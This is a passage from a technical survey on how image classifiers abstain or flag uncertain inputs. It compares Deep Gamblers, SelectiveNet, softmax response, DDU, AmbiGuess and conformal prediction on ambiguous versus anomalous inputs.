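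For abstention, these faults may matter less than they seem to, because a threshold only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, describe evidential uncertainty as relative rather than absolute, meaning it may show that one input is more uncertain than another without showing how uncertain either is. *Grounding Predictive Reliability through Masked Observability* (2026) repeats this interpretation. Uncertainty values are still hard to compare across tasks. For example, the toolkit *probly* sets the final penalty weight to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, so the same vacuity may not mean the same thing on both.

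To rank unfamiliar images usefully, the network must assign them less evidence than familiar ones. The loss doesn't guarantee this unless the training data include unfamiliar examples. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) argues that high uncertainty away from the training data is an intentional result of the method's starting assumptions and penalty. These encourage the network to start with little evidence, but they don't determine how much it assigns to an unseen image.

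Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than as measures of uncertainty. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, detection improved whenever they reduced λ, which raises the target amount of evidence for familiar images. This makes sense for a detector, since a higher target leaves more room for unfamiliar images to fall below it. It would be strange for a measure of uncertainty, because changing λ adds no information.

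The proposed remedy is to train many networks on different subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This detected unfamiliar images and errors better than the ordinary evidential methods did, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It also loses much of the original saving in computation, because all the networks have to be trained first.

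Some users accept the criticism but keep the method as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models clicks on ranked results, acknowledges proofs that minimising an evidential loss can concentrate the whole distribution on a single point. To prevent this, it relies on an extra term that rewards spread and on early stopping. The resulting score can be useful, but its size depends partly on when training stopped.

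### The most rejected digits

In their second demonstration, Liu and colleagues listed the ten MNIST test images with the largest reserves and the ten with the highest entropy. The two images with the highest entropy were a 2 and a 7 that a person could easily read, while the two with the largest reserves did not look like digits. They considered this a qualitative advantage of their method.

If the network mistook the 2 for a 7, rejecting the image would have prevented an error, even though a person could easily read it. Liu and colleagues did not report whether the network labelled these images correctly. Their comparison measures agreement with human judgement, which is relevant to semantic uncertainty, but they used only their own judgement.

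This result could arise because entropy includes small probabilities spread over many classes. A legible 2 that slightly resembles many other digits can have higher entropy than an image that is ambiguous between two digits. Ranking by one minus the largest probability would reverse their order, so a third list using that measure would have been useful.

How a network is trained may matter more than which score is used, since the gambler-trained network rejected almost the same images whether the score was the reserve or the largest probability. Comparing the reserve from one network with the entropy from another can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the training.

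The top two places are also weak evidence of how a classifier would perform. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so at 99% coverage the classifier abstains on 100 of them, and the order of those 100 makes no difference. Liu and colleagues showed the 30 most rejected images after 1, 10 and 30 epochs, to illustrate how the list changes during training. They did not say how many of these images people found unreadable, or give a matching list of 30 for entropy.

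### An outlier on the boundary

In the remaining demonstration, Liu and colleagues drew two overlapping classes of points on a plane from normal distributions centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each with a variance of 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to tell the classes apart. The test data also contained a third cluster, centred at (5, −5) with a variance of 0.5, which the network had not seen in training.

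The gambler-trained network correctly gave high reserves to the ambiguous points along the border between the two classes, and lowering the threshold from 0.999 to 0.5 widened the rejected band. For the outliers, Liu and colleagues chose the highest threshold that rejected the whole third cluster. The classifier had to reject most of the other points as well when it used entropy, but when it used the reserve, it rejected the outliers about as readily as the points on the border.

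The position of the third cluster makes this result hard to interpret. If the two classes are equally common, the logarithm of the ratio of their true probabilities at a point (x, y) is

½[(x + 1)² + (y + 1)² − (x − 1)² − (y − 1)²] = 2(x + y)

The boundary between the classes is therefore the line x + y = 0, and the centre of the outlier cluster lies exactly on it.

| Point | True log-odds | Probability of the likelier class | Distance from the nearer class centre |
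|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.982 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| (5, −5) | 0 | 0.5 | 7.21 |
| (5, 5) | 20 | 0.999999998 | 5.66 |

At (5, −5), the true class probabilities are equal and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. A score that doesn't measure distance can therefore reject the centre of the outlier cluster just because it lies on the boundary.

The rest of the cluster is harder to reject. If the variance of 0.5 applies to each coordinate separately, x + y has a standard deviation of 1 within the cluster. To reject 99% of the outliers, a score based on the true class probabilities would have to reject every point where x + y is between about −2.6 and 2.6. That band also contains 66% of the points from the two ordinary classes. So entropy, which rejected the outliers only along with most of the other data, performed roughly as it would have with perfect class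 probabilities.

The ideal reserve would do no better, because with two classes and any useful payoff it depends only on the larger probability, so its rejected region is also a band of constant width along x + y = 0. The trained network rejected the outliers so early that it must have departed from this ideal. It may have learned a band that widens away from the training data, which would reject a point near (5, −5) even if it is some distance from the line.

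This would be useful, but it differs from recognising that a point is unfamiliar, because a widening band would still leave (5, 5) on the accepted side. Liu and colleagues tested only one outlier position, and another cluster at (5, 5) could have distinguished the two explanations.

The point (5, 5) is 5.66 standard deviations from the nearer class centre, and only about one in nine million points from that class would be that far away. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should reject it, but a score based on the class probabilities would accept it because the estimated chance of error is only about two in a billion. If a third class occupied that part of the plane, the classifier would mislabel its members with near certainty.

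## Do trained rejection scores beat scores computed from the class probabilities?

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on three photo datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), and cats and dogs. These benchmarks measure how many errors remain when the classifier can abstain. The test images come from the learned classes and few are blends, so the results are little help in judging how the method handles in-between or anomalous inputs.

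### The 2019 benchmark

The benchmark compared the reserve with three other scores. Softmax response is one minus the largest class probability from an ordinary network. The dropout score measures how much the predictions vary over 100 passes. SelectiveNet learns its score during training. All the networks used versions of VGG-16, a standard image network. Liu and colleagues copied the figures for the other three scores from the *SelectiveNet* paper (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019).

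| Coverage on CIFAR-10 | Deep Gamblers, payoff 2.2 | SelectiveNet | Dropout | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.12% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 90% | 2.19% | 2.43% | 2.92% | 2.89% |
| 80% | 0.66% | 0.86% | 1.08% | 1.05% |
| 70% | 0.43% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.42% |

The gambler-trained network made fewer errors before it rejected anything, so its lower error at 80% coverage doesn't have to come from a better score. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, rejecting 20% by softmax response left 84 of its network's 679 errors, while rejecting 20% by the reserve left 53 of 612. If the reserve had removed the same share of errors as softmax response, about 76 would have remained, so starting with fewer errors accounts for roughly 8 of the 31-error difference. The other 23 could come from a better score or from a network whose errors are easier to detect with any score.

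At 70% coverage, the reserve left 30 errors, softmax response left 29 and SelectiveNet left 22. With so few errors, small differences mean little. The error bars don't establish whether the differences are reliable either, because Liu and colleagues estimated them from networks with neighbouring payoffs instead of repeating the same training run.

SVHN gives a fairer comparison because the gambler-trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network at full coverage, with an error of 3.24% against 3.21%. At 80% coverage, its error was 0.51%, compared with 0.53% for SelectiveNet and 0.61% for both dropout and softmax response. This suggests the reserve ranked errors better than softmax response did on an ordinary network, though the difference was only about 21 errors among the nearly 21,000 images labelled at that coverage.

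Choosing a separate payoff for each coverage sometimes made the results worse, although it should have helped. At 85% coverage on CIFAR-10, the payoff that did best on the validation images gave a test error of 1.24%, compared with 1.09% for the network in the table. The validation set had only 2,000 images, so at 80% coverage and an error of 0.66%, the choice of payoff would depend on about 11 mistakes.

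On cats and dogs, the best single network used a payoff of 2. With two classes, a bet of 5p on each then returns 10p whichever is correct, the same as keeping 10p in reserve. Many different reserves therefore give the same loss. The network still had a lower error than softmax response, both at 90% coverage (0.59% against 1.10%) and at full coverage (2.93% against 3.58%). A better classifier is an easier explanation for these results than anything the network learned from the loss about when to reserve.

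### How SelectiveNet learns what to reject

SelectiveNet has three outputs that share most of the network. One predicts the class, another gives a selection value g between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary output also predicts the class but is used only during training. A higher g favors answering, so the rejection score is 1 − g.

The designer chooses a target coverage c before training. For a group of images with losses ℓᵢ and selection values gᵢ, the selective loss is

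Σᵢ gᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ gᵢ + λ · max(0, c − ḡ)²

Here ḡ is the average selection value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for answering too rarely. Geifman and El-Yaniv used λ = 32.

Suppose an easy image has a loss of 0.1 and a hard one a loss of 2, and the target coverage is 80%. If both have g = 1, the selective loss is 1.05. Lowering g to 0.6 for the hard image reduces the loss to 0.81 and meets the target. Lowering it to 0.2 would reduce the weighted average to 0.42, but coverage would fall to 60% and the penalty would add 1.28. The network can therefore lower its loss by giving less weight to hard images, up to the share the coverage target allows.

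If the network ignores some images before it has learned basic visual features, it can fit the wrong subset. The auxiliary output prevents this because it is trained with an ordinary loss on every image. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the selective and auxiliary losses equal weight.

The coverage on new images can still miss the target. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 75% coverage answered 80.17% of the test images. Choosing a new threshold on separate images corrects this. These images need no labels, because coverage depends only on how many images the classifier answers. With 5,000 of them, a standard bound puts the true coverage within about two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

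Geifman and El-Yaniv argued for training a network for the specific coverage at which it will be used. They gave the example of two students who must answer five of ten exam questions, each on a different topic. The student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than the one who studies all ten. However, Geifman and El-Yaniv's results suggest that the benefit is small unless the coverages are far apart. When they moved the threshold of a network trained for 90% coverage to reach 80%, its error was 0.79%, compared with 0.86% for a network trained for 80%. At 70% coverage, the same 90% network had an error of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for a network trained for 70%. A user who wants to adjust coverage slightly can therefore keep the same network.

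They also plotted the features of a network trained for 70% coverage. Rejected images from different classes overlapped, with aeroplanes, ships and birds badly mixed, whereas an ordinary network kept its classes fairly separate even among rejected images. They suggested that SelectiveNet saves capacity by not separating images it will reject. Liu and colleagues had treated wide gaps between clusters as the sign of a good representation. Both methods reduced errors on CIFAR-10, so clear gaps between clusters do not reliably indicate how well a network can abstain.

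The images in these plots were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, some of them hard for the network to classify, so the plots don't establish where a blend of a ship and a bird would land. If such a blend landed in the central cluster of difficult images, that cluster could be useful for in-between inputs.

### Two scores from the same network

A fairer test is to train one network and rank its predictions twice, once with the trained score and once with softmax response. The errors at full coverage are then identical, so any difference comes from the ranking.

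*Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) reports such a test for three methods that use an extra output for abstention: Deep Gamblers, Self-Adaptive Training, and Self-Adaptive Training with an entropy penalty. On CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a collection of face photographs, all three generally did better when softmax response replaced that output. Feng and colleagues had observed the same thing in 2023. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* found that SelectiveNet also did better with softmax response than with its own selection output.

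The gains in the 2019 benchmark may therefore come mostly from how these losses train the classifier. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that the representation matters more than the reserve.

A shortage of training errors may explain part of this. SelectiveNet's selection output learns which training images have high losses. If the classifier eventually labels 99.9% of 50,000 training images correctly, only 50 errors remain, and images that the network has memorised have low losses even if similar new ones would not. The class outputs get more training signal, because every training image's label shows which class should score highest.

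The payoff may also matter for Deep Gamblers. When it is above 2, the ideal reserve for an exact two-way tie is zero, even though labelling the image would be wrong half the time. Softmax response gives the same image a high rejection score of 0.5, so softmax response is safer for in-between inputs if the network's probabilities reflect the ambiguity.

The SYNC method is an exception to the pattern. It uses softmax response during training to guide a separate selection score. This trained score did much better than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers with softmax response on ImageNet data, but not on CIFAR-100. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* suggests that the broader range of images in ImageNet makes softmax response better calibrated during training. But the compared networks were again trained in different ways, so we can't credit the advantage to the selection score alone.

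CIFAR-10 is also a poor dataset for comparing these scores. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* found relatively little difference between methods on it, mainly because modern networks misclassify too few of its images. The paper's own method had the lowest error on CIFAR-10 at coverages of 85% and above.

### What an entropy penalty does

The version of Self-Adaptive Training with an entropy penalty adds a multiple of the predictive entropy to the training loss, which trains the network to make its probabilities less even. With two classes, this need not change how ambiguous inputs are ranked by uncertainty, though it may seem a strange way to prepare a classifier for them.

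Let q be the true probability of class A, p the network's probability and β the weight of the penalty. If the rest of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, the best p satisfies

p − q = β · p(1 − p) · ln(p / (1 − p))

For β = 0.5, a true probability of 0.7 becomes 0.81, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. As long as β is below 1, a larger q always gives a larger p, so the penalty makes the probabilities more extreme without changing the order of the images. In this ideal case, the errors at any fixed coverage stay the same. Any improvement in practice must therefore come from changes in what the network learns.

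The penalty does make a difference, however, if a user keeps an old threshold. The image with a true probability of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.88 bits without the penalty and about 0.70 bits with it, so a threshold of 0.8 bits would catch it only in the network without the penalty. Anyone who adds an entropy penalty should therefore choose the threshold again, with particular care if the aim is to catch in-between inputs.

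### Learning to predict errors on graphs

*AbstainGNN* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares abstention methods on graphs, which are networks of connected points such as the atoms in a molecule or the members of a social group. The classifier assigns a whole graph to a class, such as toxic or non-toxic for a molecule.

The method first trains the classifier with cross-entropy, then adds a loss that pulls graphs of the same class closer together in feature space. A separate network learns to predict whether the classifier's label is correct, and its output determines whether the method abstains.

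They ranked eight methods by their errors at nine coverages between 10% and 95%. The table gives the average rank on each collection, where 1 is best.

| Collection | AbstainGNN | Softmax response | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 1.0 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| MUTAG | 1.0 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| NCI1 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| COLLAB | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

Softmax response ranked above Deep Gamblers on all five datasets. On PROTEINS, the average error of Deep Gamblers rose from 24.7% to 25.8% as coverage fell from 95% to 80%, so over this range it rejected slightly more correct predictions than random rejection would have. The error of softmax response fell from 23.9% to 20.7%. Deep Gamblers became useful at low coverage, but at 10% coverage its error was still 7.8%, compared with 3.4% for softmax response.

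AbstainGNN provides the strongest evidence here for a trained score. At 80% coverage, its error was 19.3% on PROTEINS and 19.9% on IMDB-BINARY, compared with 20.7% and 22.0% for softmax response. But the extra loss also changes its classifier, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the trained score. Applying softmax response to AbstainGNN's own classifier would be a fairer test.

The design of the error predictor made a large difference. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with a simpler network that ignored the connections in the graph, the error at 80% coverage rose to 25.5% on PROTEINS and 24.6% on IMDB-BINARY, both worse than softmax response on an ordinary classifier. Some of the datasets are also small. MUTAG has 188 graphs, which leaves about 38 for testing, so one more error at full coverage changes the result by more than two percentage points.

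### Failure detection when the images change

Failure detection is the task of finding a classifier's wrong labels, whatever caused them. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared scores for this task, including ones based on Bayesian uncertainty, softmax, and a network's internal features. It tested them on a wide range of collections of medical images, from 28 × 28 to 512 × 512 pixels. None consistently beat softmax confidence across the collections.

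The medical benchmark tested familiar kinds of image, and the paper argues that researchers should evaluate error detection on such images separately from related tasks. A score can be poor at finding ordinary errors but good at detecting images from an unfamiliar scanner, or the reverse. The benchmark also did not cover every method, so another score might still beat softmax.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) extended the comparison to realistic changes in the images and concluded that no prevalent method outperforms a softmax baseline across a range of failure sources. How the methods ranked may depend on the dataset, since results differed between them. The paper recommends testing on varied data and comparing methods that separate research fields developed for the same goal.

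It also describes a numerical error that can make softmax look worse than it is. Computers often store probabilities with 32 bits, which give about seven significant digits. Suppose there are two classes and an image's top raw score leads the other by 20. Its top probability is 0.999999998, which rounds to exactly 1 in 32 bits. An image with a lead of 25 also gets 1, so the two images tie. Using 64 bits keeps their probabilities distinct. The problem affects only very confident predictions, so it matters most at low coverage, where the classifier has to choose among those predictions.

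Softmax scores have a good record, but they can become less reliable when the inputs change. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish photographs from images made by the generator Stable Diffusion, then tested it on images from five other generators. The predicted probability was a good rejection score for images from Stable Diffusion but a worse one for images from the other generators.

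Their alternative combines several scores. One is the entropy of repeated dropout predictions, and another is the variance of a Gaussian process, which tends to be low near training examples and higher away from them. The rest measure how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the network's weights. The individual scores don't need an abstention output, but the combination is trained, using an optimisation procedure that learns each score's weight and the threshold.

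The combined score rejected about 70% of the wrong predictions on images from new generators. This figure is hard to interpret without the coverage, because rejecting 70% of all images at random would also remove about 70% of the errors. Yumlembam and colleagues report that the classifier accepted most correct predictions for photographs and Stable Diffusion images, but sometimes rejected correct ones for newer generators. The combined score rejected about 61% of successful deliberate attacks, while the Gaussian process alone rejected up to 80%.

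An image from a new generator is unfamiliar, but it still belongs to the learned class "AI-generated". So a good result on such images doesn't show that a score would detect an input that belongs to neither class, such as a medical scan. It is also weak evidence of how the score would handle inputs between the two classes, such as a photograph that someone has partly repainted with an image generator.

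No trained score consistently leads across these studies. AbstainGNN had the best overall rank on all five of its collections, but they all contain graphs. The tests also measured errors at different coverages, not how well the score detects blends or unknown classes. Softmax response is a sensible default for reducing errors on familiar data, and a trained score should have to beat it on the same network before replacing it.

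### An abstention class trained on outliers

The losses for SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and AbstainGNN don't require examples of anomalous inputs. Thulasidasan and colleagues (2021) took the more direct approach of collecting example outliers and training an extra class to recognise them. For example, a digit classifier would have an eleventh class, trained on outliers such as letters or pictures of clothing. Training can use ordinary cross-entropy, with "outlier" as the correct label for those images.

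The best possible output for the extra class at an input x is

r(x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

Here p(x) measures how common inputs like x are among the familiar images, q(x) measures how common they are among the example outliers, and π is the share of outliers in training. The output is therefore the probability that an image came from the example outliers.

Suppose half the training images are digits and half are letters, with all ten digits and all 26 letters equally common. If a handwritten O looks exactly like a 0, the extra class should get a probability of 0.28 for every such image. With five letter images for every digit image, it should get 0.66, and the classifier would reject clear zeros. Changing the number of letter images doesn't change the order in which r ranks images, so a different threshold could prevent these rejections. But replacing the letters with pictures of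 clothing would change the order.

The two overlapping classes of points used by Liu and colleagues show how strongly the result depends on the outliers chosen. Suppose a designer adds the cluster at (5, −5) to the training data as an outlier class. An ideal classifier would then reject points near (5, −5) with great confidence. At (5, 5), however, it would give the outlier class a probability of practically zero. That point is far from both the outlier cluster and the class centred at (1, 1), but it is much more likely under the latter, and the classifier only compares the two. A real network might behave differently so far from its training data, but the loss would not train it to reject the point.

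The extra class also doesn't help detect ambiguous inputs unless the example outliers are ambiguous. At (0, 0), halfway between the two ordinary classes, the ideal outlier probability is again close to zero. The ordinary classes are tied at almost 0.5, so softmax response can still flag the point. A rejection score of one minus the largest ordinary class probability would rise both for this tie and for inputs that resemble the example outliers, but it wouldn't show which of the two caused the rise.

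A designer could try to cover in-between inputs by adding blends to the outlier collection, but the kind of blend would matter, just as the kind of outlier does. As with mixup, training on overlaid pixels would do little to make the network reject a 9 turned on its side.

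## Can a system tell ambiguous inputs from anomalous ones?

Ambiguous and anomalous inputs call for different responses, so a classifier's user may want to know why it abstained. Four inputs to a digit classifier show why one score isn't enough to distinguish them.

| Input | Entropy | Similarity to training images | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 9 | Low | High | Accept the label |
| Untidy digit between 6 and 9 | High | High | Ask a person to choose |
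| Letter K, with probability spread over many digits | High | Low | Look for a missing class or a faulty source |
| Teapot, with probability 0.98 on 0 | Low | Low | Look for a missing class or a faulty source |

A threshold on entropy accepts the teapot along with the clear 9. A threshold on similarity catches the K and the teapot but accepts the untidy digit. Using two thresholds to define a range of entropy doesn't help either. If the teapot has 0.1 bits of entropy, the untidy digit 1 bit and the K 2 bits, any range that includes both anomalies also includes the untidy digit.

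Separating ambiguous inputs from anomalous ones takes at least two measurements. Mutual information could be the second, but it requires several networks and tends to rise and fall with the average entropy of their individual predictions.

### Density first, then entropy

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) gets both measurements from one network and one pass per image. The method comes from Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They train a classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, then run the training images through it once more and record the features from its last convolutional layer. For each class c, they calculate the average feature vector μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how widely the features spread in each direction. The density at a new feature vector z is

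q(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here π_c is the class's share of the training images and N is the density of a normal distribution. A high q(z) means the new image's features lie where training images are common.

DDU checks the density before the entropy:

1. If the density is low, the input is anomalous, and the system ignores the softmax probabilities.
2. If the density is high and the entropy is also high, the input is ambiguous.
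3. If the density is high and the entropy is low, the system gives the label.

The designer can choose the density threshold from familiar images alone, for example by using the value that 99% of training images exceed.

The order matters because softmax entropy can take almost any value on an unfamiliar input. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a related result using ensembles. Suppose an ensemble gives a teapot and an ambiguous digit the same predictive entropy, 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.6 bits for the teapot and 0.1 for the digit. The average member entropy is then 0.4 bits for the teapot and 0.9 for the digit, so at least one member must give the teapot the lower entropy. If that member were deployed alone, ranking inputs by entropy would make the teapot look less suspicious than the digit.

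DDU checks density before entropy, so it labels an input that is both ambiguous and unfamiliar as anomalous without checking its entropy. For example, a sideways 9 could have low density because the training digits were upright, and DDU would then label it anomalous even if its probabilities were split evenly between 6 and 9. A user who wants to know whether an input is ambiguous as well as unfamiliar can record both its density and its entropy.

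### Keeping unfamiliar features apart

The density is useless if the network gives a teapot the same features as a 0. This is called feature collapse. To discourage it, Mukhoti and colleagues want distances between features to stay roughly in line with distances between inputs:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower limit stops different images from being mapped to the same features, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in an image from causing huge changes in its features.

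Mukhoti and colleagues use a network with residual connections, in which a block adds its result g(x) to its input x instead of replacing it. They also apply spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. If g stretches distances by at most a factor of 0.5, the distance between two inputs after the block is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it was before, so different inputs cannot collapse to the same point. If the factor can exceed 1, this guarantee no longer holds. For their digit test, they set the limit on each layer at 3, so the support for the method comes from experiments rather than from this guarantee.

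Distance between images is also an imperfect measure of how much their content differs. A brighter photograph of a cat can differ from the original in more pixels than a photograph of another animal in the same pose does.

### The test with ambiguous digits

Standard MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, so Mukhoti and colleagues made Ambiguous-MNIST by blending the compressed versions of two digits and reconstructing an image from the blend. They gave each image several labels, sampled from the predictions of an ensemble. Their training set was half ambiguous images and half ordinary digits. They then measured how well each score separated test digits of both kinds from pictures of clothing.

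| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Entropy did about equally well in all three networks, because many ambiguous digits had as much entropy as the clothing. Density's performance depended heavily on the network, and it did worse than entropy in LeNet. In the ResNet, density separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, and the densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped. DDU's first step should produce this result, because both kinds of digit are familiar. Entropy can then separate the clear digits from the ambiguous ones.

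A second experiment tested the distinction in active learning, where a system chooses which images a person should label next. The network usually learns more from an unfamiliar image than from an ambiguous one, whose label is partly a matter of chance. The pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The system started with 20 labelled digits and requested five more labels at a time. When it chose images by feature density, accuracy on ordinary test digits reached 70% after 240 labels. When it used softmax entropy, accuracy never rose much above 50%. The gap was smaller when the pool contained only ordinary digits. Feature density then reached 90% after 160 labels, and softmax entropy reached it after 245.

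The normal distributions could also supply class probabilities, which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues keep both because the distributions that best describe where the features lie generally don't predict the class best. On CIFAR-10, the two approaches had nearly the same accuracy, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.1% with the normal distributions and 2.2% with softmax.

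### A midpoint can look novel

DUQ, an earlier method that also needs only one pass, gives each class a centre in feature space and measures how close an input is to the nearest one. In simplified form, its score for class c is

k_c = exp(−r_c² / 2)

where r_c is the distance to the centre of class c, in units that the designer sets. The input counts as uncertain when even the largest k_c is small.

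Mukhoti and colleagues object that DUQ gives an ambiguous input between two class centres a similar uncertainty to a novel input, because the ambiguous input is far from both centres. Suppose the centres for 6 and 9 are 6 units apart. A digit halfway between them is 3 units from each, so its largest score is 0.011. An unfamiliar image on the far side of the 9, 3 units from that centre and 9 from the other, has the same largest score.

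DDU doesn't automatically avoid this problem. Suppose two equally common classes have features that form round clusters in two dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. A density threshold that accepts 99% of the training data is then about 1% of the density at a cluster's centre. If the centres are 6 apart, the density at the midpoint is 2.2% of the peak, so DDU accepts an input there as familiar and can label it ambiguous because its class probabilities are evenly split. If the centres are 8 apart, the midpoint density is only 0.07% of the peak, and DDU classifies the same kind of input as anomalous.

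The wide gaps between clusters that Liu and colleagues saw as a strength of the gambler's loss could therefore make this diagnosis worse. The digit test avoided this problem because its training set contained many ambiguous digits. An image between 6 and 9 could carry either label, so such images would stretch both classes' distributions towards the midpoint. This does not happen when DDU is trained only on clear digits.

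### Generated ambiguous images

To test monitors on ambiguity, researchers need many images that are ambiguous to people and not just to one network. High entropy was a poor way to find such images in the MNIST test set. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, took the 300 images with the highest entropy out of 10,000 and considered only 18 of them possibly ambiguous. The others included invalid digits and clear digits that were hard for the network to classify.

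The tool AmbiGuess makes ambiguous images without using the classifier under test. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, because an autoencoder trained on all ten digits might place the 4s between the 0s and the 7s, and a blend of 0 and 7 would then come out as a 4. Training also pushes the two classes into separate clusters with a gap between them. Images decoded from points in that gap tend to share features of both classes. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability of each class, and AmbiGuess keeps a test image only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

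Weiss and colleagues generated ambiguous images of digits and clothing, with 20,000 training and 10,000 test images for each. They trained four kinds of network with and without the ambiguous training images. The averages for digits show the effect of including them.

| Measured on ambiguous test digits | Trained with ambiguous digits | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 1.22 | 0.73 |
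| Correct label among the top two | 98% | 64% |
| Top two labels are the intended pair | 95% | 32% |

A network trained only on ordinary digits was less uncertain about ambiguous digits than one also trained on ambiguous images, and its uncertainty was usually not between the right two classes. A DenseNet had an average entropy of 0.31 without ambiguous training images and 0.96 with them. This is the most direct evidence so far that when a network is trained on clear examples, its predictive entropy can stay low on inputs that fall between classes.

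Weiss and colleagues also examined Ambiguous-MNIST and found that 37% of its supposedly ambiguous images had labels for only one class. The DDU test may therefore have been easier for entropy than a test with truly ambiguous digits would be. Their own images have a weakness too, because a network produced the ambiguity labels. They inspected a sample and found a few bad images, including a plain 0 to which the discriminator had given some probability of being a 1 because of a barely visible line. They left a proper study with human labellers to later work.

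### Are good ambiguity monitors good at other inputs?

Weiss and colleagues used these images to compare 16 monitors, programs that flag network outputs that may be wrong. Each monitor had to separate ordinary test images from four other kinds: ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted (by noise or blur, for example) and invalid. For the digit networks, the invalid images were pictures of clothing. The table gives the AUROC for some of the monitors on digits.

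| Monitor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| One minus the largest probability | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.97 | – | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84 | – | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Distance from training activations | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

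The monitors that did best on ambiguous inputs did worse on invalid ones, and vice versa. In networks trained on digits, distance from the training activations caught nearly all the clothing images, but it ranked an ambiguous digit as more typical than an ordinary one in about 69% of pairs. Networks trained on clothing showed a similar pattern. Entropy scored 0.92 on ambiguous images and 0.74 on invalid ones, while distance scored 0.32 and 0.95. Weiss and colleagues concluded that developers need several different monitors, which supports DDU's use of two scores.

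All the networks in this comparison were trained on ambiguous images so that ambiguous test images would not also be unfamiliar. This isolates the effect of ambiguity, but it makes the separation between what entropy and distance detect look cleaner than it would be for most classifiers. With ordinary training data, entropy would probably detect fewer ambiguous digits, and distance might detect more.

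How well a monitor detects anomalies can also depend on its training data. The autoencoder detected clothing shown to a digit network almost perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.49 for digits shown to a clothing network. An autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct complicated images can also reconstruct simple ones, so its error on digits stays small.

### Two labels or none

A classifier can also report its doubt by returning a set of labels. In the conformal method that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe, two labels signal an ambiguous input and an empty set signals a novel one. The method needs a measure of how strange an input would be as an example of each class, and a calibration set of labelled images that the network did not train on. For a candidate label y, it calculates

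p_y = (1 + number of calibration images of class y that are at least as strange) / (n_y + 1)

where n_y is the number of calibration images of that class. It keeps the label if p_y is greater than a chosen error rate ε.

Suppose there are 99 calibration images each of 6 and 9, ε is 0.05, and strangeness is the distance from the centre of the class. If 11 of the 6s and 7 of the 9s are at least as strange as an untidy digit, its p-values are 0.12 and 0.08, so both labels stay in the set. No calibration image is as strange as a teapot, so both of its p-values are 0.01 and the set is empty.

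This interpretation depends on the measure of strangeness. Many conformal classifiers use one minus the softmax probability of the candidate label instead of a distance. Suppose the network is confident about nearly all the calibration images and gives the true label a probability of 0.5 or less for only two of the 99 in each class. A digit that it splits evenly between 6 and 9 then has a p-value of 0.03 for both labels, so its set is empty and it looks anomalous rather than ambiguous. The teapot that the network calls a 0 with probability 0.98 would probably keep that label and look like a clear digit.

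### What conformal coverage guarantees

Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. (Work on conformal prediction usually calls this probability "coverage", which here does not mean the share of inputs that get a label.) The proof assumes only that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. With 99 calibration images and ε = 0.05, the method drops the true label only if the new image is among the five strangest of the 100, which has a 5% chance of happening. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, although the sets will be larger.

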